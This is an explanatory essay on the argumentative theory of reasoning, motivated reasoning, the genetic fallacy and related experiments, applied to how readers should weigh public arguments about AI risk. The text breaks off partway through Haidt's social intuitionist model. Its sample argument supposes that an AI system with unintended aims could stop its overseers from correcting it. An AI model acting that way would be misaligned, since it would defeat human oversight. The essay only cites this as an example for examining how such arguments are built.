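# The argumentative theory of reasoning and what it implies for arguments about AI risk

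## What it means to start from the conclusion

People often settle on a conclusion first and look for reasons afterwards. One explanation is the argumentative theory of the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, which holds that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their arguments. The habit matters most when a general audience has to rely on arguments it cannot fully check, as in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatens human survival.

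Here is a short argument of the kind that appears in newspapers:

> Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at almost every task. No one can reliably tell what such a system is aiming at. A system with the wrong aims and more ability than its overseers could prevent them from correcting it. Building one in the next few years would therefore put everyone at risk.

Two people could have arrived at this argument in different ways. Anna, a software engineer, thought of dangerous AI as a film plot until a colleague took her through these steps. She looked for a mistake, didn't find one and changed her mind. Ben has expected machines to turn on people since he was a teenager. When an editor asked him for a paragraph, he chose premises that led to what he already believed. Readers would see the same four sentences whether Anna or Ben wrote them. Someone could also argue for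 the opposite conclusion, for instance by saying that people build these systems, pay for their electricity and can switch them off. That writer might have been reassured by the argument or might always have found the fear silly.

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), distinguish inferences from arguments. An inference is a mental process that ends in a new belief, while an argument is a set of premises laid out together with the conclusion they support. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, they warn against confusing the causal steps of an inference with the logical steps of an argument. This distinction explains why the wording cannot show who started from the conclusion. The order of the sentences happened to match Anna's thinking but not Ben's.

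Anna and Ben are both "concerned", the usual label for people who give AI catastrophe a high probability. The concerned argue that AI systems more capable than people may pursue aims nobody intended, and that people may be unable to stop them. The "skeptical" give catastrophe a low probability. They doubt that such systems will arrive soon, that the systems would have unintended aims, or that people would fail to notice and intervene. People in either group may reason well or badly. The Forecasting Research Institute used both labels in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project with 22 participants. Its concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. Its skeptical group, mainly people with strong records in general forecasting, put it at 0.12 percent.

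### Intuition, reasoning and bias

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that produced it. *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016) illustrates this with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People's immediate intuition is that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Reasoning is consciously finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion, as someone does when working through that sum.

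Mercier and Sperber argue that every argument rests on an intuitive judgment that the conclusion follows from the premises. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am." Most people believe that they exist without looking for a reason. If they do look for one, Descartes's immediately strikes them as good, although philosophers still dispute what makes it good. Anna, too, must at some point have simply found that the last sentence seemed to follow. An appeal to intuition in an argument is therefore no sign that its author started from the conclusion.

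Myside bias is the tendency to look for reasons that support one's own view and neglect reasons against it. Mercier describes a couple choosing between two apartments. Martin, who prefers the one in Brooklyn, mentions the lower rent and his own shorter commute. He leaves it to Sarah, who prefers Soho, to point out that her commute would be longer. The bias also affects what people choose to read. In an experiment Mercier reports, participants judged which of two paintings other people would prefer, then chose which reviews to read based on their titles. They tended to choose reviews that seemed likely to favor the painting they had picked.

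Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, beyond what the evidence warrants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account of how it works. It distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion, whatever it may be, from "directional" goals, which favor one particular conclusion. A person with a directional goal searches memory for facts and rules that could support the wanted conclusion, and tries to combine them into a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If the person can't construct one, they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. For example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well may recall more of her past successes than her failures. She feels that she has been objective because she does not notice that her search was one-sided.

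This makes motivated reasoning hard to detect, even in oneself. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary reliance on earlier beliefs. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the experiments of the time without reference to wishes, arguing that people may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already think. Suppose a skeptic of AI risk owns shares in an AI company and has also watched many predictions about AI fail. His shares give him a motive to dismiss the risk, but his experience would lead him to dismiss it anyway. Some researchers use "motivated reasoning" for any one-sided and careless search for reasons. The narrower sense, which requires a wish, separates the influence of motives from that of earlier beliefs.

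### Order, search and dependence

The general term for building an argument for a conclusion one already holds is conclusion-first construction. People who accuse an author of it usually have one or more of these claims in mind:

- **Order.** The author held the conclusion before assembling the argument.
- **Search.** The author looked only for supporting reasons.
- **Dependence.** The author would have kept the conclusion had the argument failed.

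In his 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice among those concerned about AI risk, describes a "clever arguer" who starts from the conclusion. Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. The owners bid for the arguer's services, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a page, in ink, that box B contains the diamond. Above that he lists the signs that favor B, such as a blue stamp, and omits any that favor A. Nothing he adds can change the line he has already written. Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer who lists the signs on both boxes, applies the laws of probability, and only then writes down an 85 percent chance that the diamond is in box B.

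Most authors fall somewhere between the two, and the three claims can come apart.

Starting from the conclusion can mean only that the conclusion came before the argument, as a hypothesis usually does in science. For example, a researcher feels uneasy about a new way of training AI systems. She spends months trying to show that her worry is wrong, asks colleagues who disagree for their best objections, and would drop the worry if her case failed. Her case holds up, and she publishes it.

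Starting from a conclusion can bias someone's search for evidence without biasing how they judge what they find. For example, a debating club assigns a student who has no opinion about AI risk to argue that fears about AI are overblown. He collects only material for his side, and it convinces him. If the material had turned out to be worthless, he would still have no opinion.

*Dependence alone.* A civil servant with no prior view reads both sides of the debate about AI risk for a year, and one argument persuades her that the risk is serious. She takes a job with an organization that works on it, and her friends come to share her view. Ten years later she writes the argument up. She reached her belief through that argument, after a fair search, but she would still believe it if someone refuted the argument tomorrow.

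Philosophers discuss dependence as the "basing relation", which links a belief to the reasons for which a person holds it. Bondy (2017), *Epistemic basing relation*, describes one account on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets out a famous hard case by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. All the available evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards, which he trusts, indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that does show the client is innocent of it. Without the cards, the reasoning could not have persuaded him, because he shares the general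 wish to believe that the culprit has been found. Lehrer means the case to suggest that the lawyer nevertheless knows his client is innocent, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman denies it. They disagree about the lawyer's state of mind, since the case stipulates that the reasoning is correct.

The dependence claim can also be true of someone who has done nothing wrong. The encyclopedia compares a belief with two sufficient reasons to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on either the corner legs or the middle one. A skeptic with three independent grounds for his view may have room for only one in a letter to the editor. If that one failed, he would rightly keep his conclusion. The claim becomes a criticism only when someone would keep the belief even after losing every good reason for it.

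Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. An author's earlier statements can show that the conclusion came before the argument. Missing objections suggest a one-sided search, although a short article may omit them for lack of space. To tell whether the author's belief depends on the argument, someone has to see what the author does when the argument fails, and that rarely appears in a published text.

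Order can still affect how well people think. Kunda reports experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which some participants were told they would have to justify their judgments to others. In a simulated murder trial, those told this before they saw the evidence were less prone to give undue weight to whatever evidence came first. Those told afterwards, but before giving their verdict, judged no differently from participants who were never told.

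### What an argument's origin bears on

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) points out that neither condition depends on the arguer's motives, so an argument that Ben built backwards is as sound as the same argument from Anna. Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Klement's example is a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat; her position may still be correct. Even a thoroughly unreliable origin, such as wishful thinking or a toy that answers yes or no at random, is no evidence that a belief is false, because a random process is sometimes right. Origin does affect how much a reader should trust the steps they cannot check. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony,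 where facts about the speaker matter, from argument, where they do not. Most public arguments contain both. For example, Ben's statement that no one can reliably tell what an AI system is aiming at is a report on a technical field, and most of his readers have to take his word for it.

Readers also have to trust an author about what the article leaves out. Yudkowsky works through this problem in a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences. A coin favors either heads or tails, two to one, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. The chance that the coin favors heads depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

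- If the speaker picked those three tosses before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds. They reach 8 to 1, or 89 percent.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven tosses were tails. The odds are then 1 to 16 against, or 6 percent.
- If the speaker looks for any three heads to report and keeps quiet about the rest, the chance is about 59 percent. A heads-favoring coin almost always gives at least three heads in ten tosses, but a tails-favoring coin also does so about 70 percent of the time.

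The speaker who hunts for heads is like an author who looked for evidence on only one side. His report is some evidence, since he might have failed to find three heads, but it is much weaker than it appears. Someone who can see all ten tosses doesn't need to ask how he chose which ones to report. For the same reason, Yudkowsky advises the most caution to people hearing one side of a question for the first time. A reader who already knows the debate has probably seen the evidence for the other side, so an omission is less likely to mislead them.

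Philosophers of science have a related dispute about theories built to fit known data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) presents a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, recites them, and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both make the same prediction for the last toss, yet nearly everyone would trust the second person more, because such a run suggests a reliable method. Weak predictivism holds that a theory's history matters only as evidence of something else, such as a reliable method or independent support. Applied to arguments, this view implies that learning an author began with the conclusion gives a reader reason to look harder for omissions and weak premises, but adds little once the reader has checked for those directly.

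The weaker the direct evidence for a belief, the more its origin matters. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but Yudkowsky observes in *The Genetic Fallacy* that this no longer matters, because experiments have since established the structure. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, argues that the psychological origins of belief in God would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible evidence that God exists, but that there is none. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also unsettled, so it is reasonable to ask how someone making either forecast came to it. Yudkowsky adds that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over speculation about motives. He also warns that calling an opponent a clever arguer is an easy way to protect one's own beliefs.

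### Base rates

A reader who knows nothing about a particular author can still start from a base rate, which here is the share of articles whose authors held their conclusion before they built the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate for newspaper articles on AI risk is 70 percent. Someone opening a new article would then start from a 70 percent chance that its author did the same, and adjust that figure on learning more. If the rate were the same among authors who are concerned about AI risk and those who are skeptical of it, it would give no reason to prefer either side.

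The base rate will also differ from one claim to another. Few people write a newspaper article to find out what they think, so the rate for order is probably high. But many of those writers may have read widely on both sides, and some would change their minds if their argument failed, so we can't infer the rates for search and dependence from a high rate for order.

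## The case that reasoning evolved for persuading others

Mercier and Sperber hold that the main function of reasoning is argument. On this view, myside bias is normal, because a speaker who wants to persuade has little use for reasons against her own view. The bias would be a defect if reasoning existed to help a person find the truth.

Mercier and Sperber define a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have more than one function. People use their feet for running and walking, but the human foot is better adapted to walking, which is strong evidence that walking is its main function. Similarly, Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning can help someone plan or correct a mistaken hunch, but maintain that it is best adapted to argument.

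### Why speakers and listeners both gain

The argument starts from how much people depend on what others tell them. Someone can learn from a neighbor where to cross a river without trying every crossing, but the neighbor may be wrong or lying. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit, because speakers who gained nothing would stop talking and listeners who kept being harmed by it would stop listening.

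A few signals are proof of their own truth. Only a strong deer can grow large antlers, and anyone who says "I am not mute" shows that it is true. Most of what people tell each other comes without such proof, so listeners need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, the ability to judge both a speaker and a message. Listeners trust a speaker more when the speaker seems competent and well-meaning, and children begin to do this at age three. Listeners also notice when a claim conflicts with something they already believe.

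The safest response to such a conflict is to reject the claim, but a listener who always did so would miss useful information and keep his mistaken beliefs. Speakers would lose out too, because they couldn't pass on true information that the listener won't take on trust. A speaker can sometimes overcome this distrust by pointing to her authority, for example by mentioning that she is a doctor. Otherwise she can start from premises the listener already accepts and show him that rejecting her conclusion would be inconsistent with them.

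Suppose a woman tells her neighbor that the usual crossing has become dangerous. He crossed last week and doesn't believe her. She reminds him that it has rained for three days and points out that the water now covers a rock they both use as a marker. He can look at the rock himself, so he no longer needs to decide whether she is honest, and she has convinced someone who would not have taken her word. Mercier and Sperber conclude that reasoning evolved because exchanges like this made communication more reliable, and so more valuable to both sides. They acknowledge that archaeology can hardly confirm that early humans argued this way, but note that anthropologists have often seen people arguing in small traditional societies.

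According to the 2011 article, people who look for reasons to defend their own decisions are mostly preparing for an argument they may have to face. Mercier and Sperber's 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, treats justifying oneself as a second main function of reasoning, alongside persuading others. People need to know whom they can rely on, and an action alone is often hard to interpret. A guest who leaves dinner early could be ill, bored or rude. If he explains that his babysitter has to go home, his hosts think better of him. They also learn what to expect from him, because he has implied that he would otherwise have stayed. His explanation can have both effects even if he was bored.

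Adding self-justification lets the theory explain more cases in which people start with a conclusion and then find reasons for it. Persuasion explains why people collect reasons when they expect a disagreement, while self-justification also explains why they offer reasons for things they have already done, including things nobody has challenged. The addition also makes the theory harder to refute, because a reason that persuades no one may still have protected the speaker's reputation.

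### What the theory predicts

Mercier and Sperber recognize that readers may dismiss an evolutionary claim as a "just so story", a plausible tale that no one can check. They respond by deriving predictions about how people reason now.

If reasoning evolved for persuading others, people should be biased toward their own claims when they produce arguments. This is different from a general preference for confirming things. Someone who can't think of an objection to her own view should easily find one to a view she rejects.

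The theory also predicts that people will be lazy about the quality of their arguments. A speaker seldom knows which objection a listener will raise, so starting with an ordinary argument and improving it if the listener objects takes less effort than preparing a reply to every possible objection. This would explain why people gave superficial arguments in early studies that had them defend an opinion to an experimenter who never challenged them. Participants used better arguments after the psychologist Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues had them debate a topic.

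The theory predicts that listeners will be more demanding than speakers, because they end up with false beliefs if they accept bad arguments and miss true information if they reject good ones. Mercier and Sperber limit this prediction to listeners who want to be well informed, since someone out to win a debate will try to rebut the other side's arguments.

Finally, reasoning should work best when people with opposing views talk and share an interest in getting the answer right. Each person can look for reasons on one side and leave the other side to someone more motivated to find them. Experiments on group problem-solving support this for some kinds of problem. When everyone already agrees, nobody has a reason to look for flaws, and members leave with more arguments for what they already thought.

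### Why this is awkward for the older view

The older view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning exists to improve an individual's own beliefs and decisions. Many psychologists today add that it does so by correcting mistaken intuitions. On this view, people can still make mistakes because their memory and patience are limited. It is harder to explain why they miss flaws in their own ideas but easily find the same kinds of flaw in someone else's.

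In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants try to discover an experimenter's rule for making sets of three numbers. The experimenter gives 2, 4, 6 as an example, and participants propose sets of their own. Someone who suspects "three even numbers in ascending order" will typically try 8, 10, 12, which fits that guess and so cannot expose a broader rule such as "any ascending numbers". Mercier and Sperber do not count this as bias. They compare it to looking for your keys where you remember leaving them, which usually works. They are more interested in the finding that fewer than one participant in ten managed to test a guess by trying to prove it wrong, even when the experimenter told them to. More people tried when the guess supposedly came from someone else.

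Another of Wason's tasks shows the effect of motive more clearly. Four cards show 4, E, 7 and K, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule. The answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about 10 percent of people get this right on their own. Erica Dawson and her colleagues replaced the rule with a stereotype about a group of people. Participants who belonged to the group and wanted to disprove the stereotype because it was unflattering answered correctly more than half the time. In every other condition, fewer than 20 percent of participants did.

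Limited memory can't account for that difference, because the logical problem was equally complex for everyone. Mercier and Sperber also describe an experiment by Asher Koriat and colleagues that used general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. People asked to give reasons for their answer were about as confident as a control group, while people asked to give reasons against it were much less overconfident. People had probably already been thinking of supporting reasons without being asked, and had not looked for any others.

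A defender of the older view could still reply that checking takes effort, and that a person who usually judges well may sensibly spend that effort on strangers' claims instead of her own. Different studies also used different arguments, so the arguments people accepted from themselves may have been better than those they rejected from others. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to get people to judge the same argument both as their own and as someone else's.

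### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) did this with a method from research on choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their answer. Mercier, one of the theory's proponents, was among the researchers.

In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States took part online. Each worked through five short logic problems, choosing from five answers and writing an explanation for each choice. They then saw each problem again, with their own answer and a different answer backed by an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and they could change their minds.

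The researchers changed one of the five reminders. Participants who had answered that problem wrongly read that they had given the correct answer, and those who had answered correctly read that they had given the most common wrong answer. The answer and argument attributed to another participant were the person's own, written a few minutes earlier. Participants rejected the argument by keeping the answer falsely attributed to them.

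At the end of the experiment, Trouche and colleagues described the switch and asked participants whether they had noticed it. They excluded the 53 percent who said yes and three people who had picked a third answer. Of the remaining 108 participants, 56 percent rejected their own argument. The group rejected 66 percent of the arguments for invalid answers and 41 percent of those for valid answers, and the share with the correct answer rose from 41 percent to 62 percent.

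That experiment couldn't show how carefully people had examined their arguments while writing them. A correct answer might have been a lucky intuition that they never checked. Trouche and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 174 people, who first gave a fast, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw the problem again, wrote an argument for their answer, and could change it. Afterward, the researchers made the same switch as before.

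| Trouche and colleagues | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| People in the main analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |

Writing an argument did not help people find their mistakes. Among the 86 people in the main analysis, 20 percent of those whose first answer was wrong changed it while writing, as did 24 percent of those whose first answer was right, a difference too small to mean anything. The same people were much better at telling good answers from bad ones when they thought the arguments were someone else's. The second experiment also makes it less likely that this improvement came merely from having seen the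 problem before, since people saw it a second time while writing their arguments and did no better.

### The people who noticed

Leaving out more than half the participants was drastic but justified, because a person who recognizes her own argument is no longer judging a stranger's. The researchers also cautiously excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed. Only 32 percent of those people in the first experiment could say which problem had been altered, so some of the others had probably been fooled as well. In the second experiment, the researchers assured half the participants that they would be paid whatever they said, and this made no difference to how many reported noticing.

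The exclusion slightly raises the overall rejection rate. In the first experiment, 64 percent of people who had answered correctly noticed, compared with 41 percent of those who had answered incorrectly. The remaining group therefore had a larger share of wrong answers than the full group, and people reject arguments for wrong answers more often. If the rejection rates of 66 percent for wrong answers and 41 percent for right ones applied to the full group's mix of answers, the total would fall from 56 percent to about 53 percent.

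A more serious problem is that participants who noticed the argument was their own may differ from the rest in ways that nobody measured. Someone who had thought hard about a problem would probably remember her argument and also find it convincing on a second reading. If everyone who noticed would have accepted their own argument, only about a quarter of all participants in the first experiment would have rejected theirs. That assumption is extreme, but it shows why we can't say that people in general would reject more than half of their own arguments. The result applies to people who did not recognize their own argument on a fairly abstract logic problem.

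The difference between 66 and 41 percent is more informative than the overall figure. Participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones in both experiments, so they were responding to the quality of what they read. They may also have been reluctant to abandon an answer they believed was their own, but that reluctance alone would have produced the same rejection rate for good and bad arguments. The experiments had 108 and 86 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

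### How good people are at evaluating

The contrast between producing and evaluating arguments depends on people being reasonably good at evaluating them, and some of the evidence that they are is weak. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo on a proposed exam for final-year students. Students whom the exam would affect were much more influenced by strong arguments for it, such as data on what graduate schools prefer, than by weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should suffer too. James Uleman and his colleagues object that this is circular, because researchers in this field choose their "strong" arguments by testing beforehand which ones people find strong. They therefore have no independent standard for judging whether people evaluate well. Logic problems like those Trouche and colleagues used avoid the circularity because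 they have a correct answer.

The philosopher Maralee Harrell is more pessimistic. In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article, she argues that people without special training are generally poor at understanding, evaluating and producing arguments. She relies partly on studies that Mercier and Sperber cite for the opposite conclusion. In one, people's judgment of who had to prove their case depended on who had spoken first. Other studies found that people reason less well when they take part in an argument than when they watch one.

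People also evaluated evidence badly in a famous experiment by Charles Lord and his colleagues, who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies had almost identical methods but opposite conclusions. Participants consistently rated the study they disagreed with as much worse. Mercier and Sperber respond that participants already had an opinion, so they treated the task as a chance to produce arguments for it rather than to evaluate the studies.

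That response may be correct, but it makes the claim about evaluation less useful. If biased evaluation always counts as production, "people evaluate arguments well" means only that they do so when they are not defending anything. Trouche and colleagues suggest a clearer distinction, based on whether a person agrees with the conclusion. People check an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it, and more thoroughly when they disagree. Since people nearly always agree with the conclusions of their own arguments, they check those arguments least.

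On this version, a reader who already fears AI would probably let a weak premise in Ben's paragraph pass, and a skeptical reader would do the same for the writer who says people can always switch the machines off. Each would be more likely to find the problem in the article they disagree with. As in the death penalty experiment, they might also find problems that aren't there.

### Other functions reasoning might have

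Jonathan Evans, a psychologist who helped show in the 1970s that people invent justifications for intuitive answers, accepts much of the theory and allows that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But he objects to Mercier and Sperber that people have since also used it to imagine the consequences of something that has never happened and act to avoid them. Biologists call this kind of change in use exaptation. Feathers, for example, are often said to have kept birds' ancestors warm before they were used for flight. Evans suggests that imagining consequences is presumably why politicians have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945. They could not have learned that restraint from past successes. He adds that people with higher general intelligence are better at solving unfamiliar problems, and that people sometimes hold back an intuitive answer when they can't find a justification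 for it.

Mercier and Sperber had already conceded in the article that reasoning sometimes corrects intuitions and helps in new situations. They ask whether these occasional benefits can explain why people have the ability to reason and why reasoning has its particular biases. They and Evans therefore disagree little about the origins of reasoning, but they do disagree about how far a person thinking alone can rely on it. Evans considers it dangerous to encourage people to trust their intuitions instead.

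Response times on logic problems give Evans some support. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball point out that people spend longest on arguments whose conclusion is believable but does not follow from the premises. Someone who only wanted support for her existing beliefs would accept such an argument quickly. Stupple and Ball infer that many people are trying to set their beliefs aside and work out the logic, even with nobody to persuade. The people who took longest on these problems also tended to be the most accurate overall.

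The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran suggest a different combination, in which private reasoning has the form of an argument between two people but serves to help one person reach new conclusions. Following the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they propose that private reasoning is a conversation people have learned to carry on in their own heads. They also notice a tension in Mercier and Sperber's account. If reasoning is for persuading, discussion should make people quicker at defending what they already think, not more willing to change their minds, as they are in the successful group experiments.

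Mercier and Sperber can answer that their theory has always included the listener. Persuasion would be pointless if nobody ever changed their mind, and listeners benefit from changing theirs when the argument is good. This deals with the tension only for people who want the right answer more than they want to win. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran admit that myside bias fits the argumentative theory better than their own, since a person deliberating alone has no good reason to look only for evidence that supports their view.

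Other critics accept that reasoning is for argument but disagree about what argument is for. Jean-Louis Dessalles objects that natural selection does not favor a trait just because it improves a group's shared knowledge. He thinks people argue to show off how well they detect lies and errors. David Pietraszewski thinks they often argue to settle conflicts of interest or to show whose side they are on, in which case who is speaking should matter as much as what they say. Dessalles's objection is partly unfair, because Mercier and Sperber's theory does include benefits to individuals. Speakers get others to believe them, and listeners get information they can trust. But neither rival theory is easy to rule out, since both also predict that people will defend their own side, though they give less reason to expect people to judge opposing arguments fairly.

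Robert Sternberg rejects the whole approach. He imagines two people arguing about whether they are in danger, perhaps from a bear. Both argue well, but the one who is wrong dies. Sternberg concludes that evolution would favor reasoning that reaches true conclusions over reasoning that persuades. The example is weaker against Mercier and Sperber than it seems, because in their account people form most beliefs through perception and intuition, which can accurately detect a bear without reasoning.

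### Whether anyone could refute it

Mercier and Sperber say their theory would be wrong if people could easily set aside their myside bias, or if the main features of reasoning fitted some other function better. They acknowledge that most of their predictions also follow from other theories, but they claim that their own explains the bias in a more principled way and brings many separate findings under one idea.

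One of Mercier and Sperber's predictions is hard to test. They say that real myside bias should appear only in argumentative situations, but shortly afterwards they say that finding the bias only in argumentative settings would be evidence against the theory. Both statements can be true if people who reason alone are often preparing for an argument, as Mercier and Sperber believe. But they also say that this preparation is mostly unconscious. An experimenter who found bias in someone thinking alone could not easily show that the person wasn't preparing for an argument, so it is unclear what finding would count against the prediction.

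A fairer test uses cases where the two theories predict different choices. In most decisions they predict the same one, because the best option is also the easiest to defend, so Mercier and Sperber concentrate on the exceptions. Itamar Simonson asked people to choose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. For some participants he added a third beer that cost more than the second but was no better. With the third beer available, more people chose the second, which now had an obvious point in its favor. The effect was stronger when people had to justify their choice, which is difficult to explain if people reason in order to choose well.

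Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb repeated this kind of experiment and also found that having to justify a choice to others made the effect stronger. But when they instead got people thinking about regret, and so about justifying the choice to themselves, the effect disappeared. People can apparently use reasoning to choose well if something directs their attention to doing so.

Critics can dispute what the exceptions show. In another experiment Mercier and Sperber cite, people chose between a small heart-shaped chocolate and a larger, more expensive one shaped like a cockroach. Sixty-eight percent chose the cockroach, although more than half thought they would enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber say these people chose wrongly because disgust is hard to defend as a reason. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran reply that our ancestors would have done well to take the larger piece of food.

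### What holds if the evolutionary story is wrong

Most of the experimental findings do not depend on how reasoning evolved. Even if people are not born with a tendency to argue for their own side but learn it as children from the arguments around them, 60 people still rejected their own arguments in the first experiment by Trouche and colleagues. People still test a stranger's guess more severely than their own, and they still become less overconfident when someone asks them for reasons against their answer. An editor looking for the weak premise in an article can therefore rely on these results and send it to someone who disagrees with the conclusion and cares about getting it right.

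The evolutionary story gives us one explanation of why these findings belong together. It also gives us more reason to expect the bias in every culture and to expect it to resist training. Mercier and Sperber say courses in critical thinking have done little to reduce the bias. They think people can learn to anticipate objections to their own views, but only with long effort against a natural tendency, and they suspect that few scientists manage it.

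Kuhn disagrees about how much people can learn. She had young adolescents argue with each other in writing about serious issues for several months. At first they mostly stated their own views and ignored their opponents'. Later they learned to answer objections and raise their own. When they then wrote essays alone on a new topic, they discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides more often than students in a matched comparison group at the same school. Her result is compatible with an evolved bias, since people can learn to control many natural tendencies, but it suggests that Mercier and Sperber may have underestimated how much practice in arguing with others can help people reason alone later.

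## The case that moral reasons are supplied after the judgment

If people mostly reason to defend what they already think, the reasons they give for a view may not be the ones that led them to it. A post hoc justification is a reason that someone gives after making a judgment and that did not cause the judgment. To find out how common these are, some psychologists have secretly influenced people's choices and then asked people to explain them. Others have argued against each reason a person gave for a moral judgment, to see whether the judgment changed.

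### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, ran what looked like a consumer survey in a store. They asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

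In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had memorized "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, memorizing the words raised the share of students who gave the related answer from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

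Some of those students were probably right. If 10 percent would have given the related answer anyway, about half of the 20 percent who gave it did not need the prompt. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in their experiments may often have been right that something else mattered more. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. But the shoppers can't have been right about quality, because there was no difference to notice.

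People can even reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrusted his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking the teacher had affected their ratings and said that these traits had made them dislike him.

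Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people make these mistakes because they infer the causes of their judgments from general ideas about what is plausible, rather than observing those causes directly. In an experiment that supports this, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted much the same. Those who had read the description apparently knew no more about its effect than the others could guess.

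On this explanation, people will often be right about their reasons, since the plausible cause is often the real one. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They report that most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and that their own predictions were about as inaccurate as the participants' explanations.

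They also describe an experiment by the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell on whether people notice that they have changed their minds. People who write an essay against their own opinion, and believe they chose to do so, tend to move toward the essay's position. When Bem and McConnell asked such people what they had thought a week earlier, these people said their opinion had been the same then, although a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. An author who sincerely says he has always held a view may therefore be mistaken about when he came to hold it.

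### Haidt's social intuitionist model

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) extended this kind of explanation to morality. At the time, many psychologists followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that people reach moral judgments by reasoning. Kohlberg studied how people reasoned about problems such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Such theories treat a person as a judge who weighs the evidence before deciding, but Haidt thinks people are usually more like lawyers defending a client. They feel at once that an act is right or wrong, and they build a case when someone asks them to justify the feeling.

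Haidt's social intuitionist model has six links, which one of his examples can illustrate. In it, a friend tells you that a man named Robert has mistreated her.

1. **Intuitive judgment.** You feel immediately that Robert behaved badly, without being aware of any steps that led you to that judgment.
2. **Post hoc reasoning.** You search for arguments that support the judgment you have already made.
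3. **Reasoned persuasion.** You present your arguments to someone who likes Robert, and she may change her mind. Haidt thinks this is rare. When it happens, he thinks the arguments work by giving her a new intuition, perhaps because she now pictures how your friend felt, and not by the force of their logic.
4. **Social persuasion.** Other friends come to share your judgment simply because you hold it, without hearing any argument.
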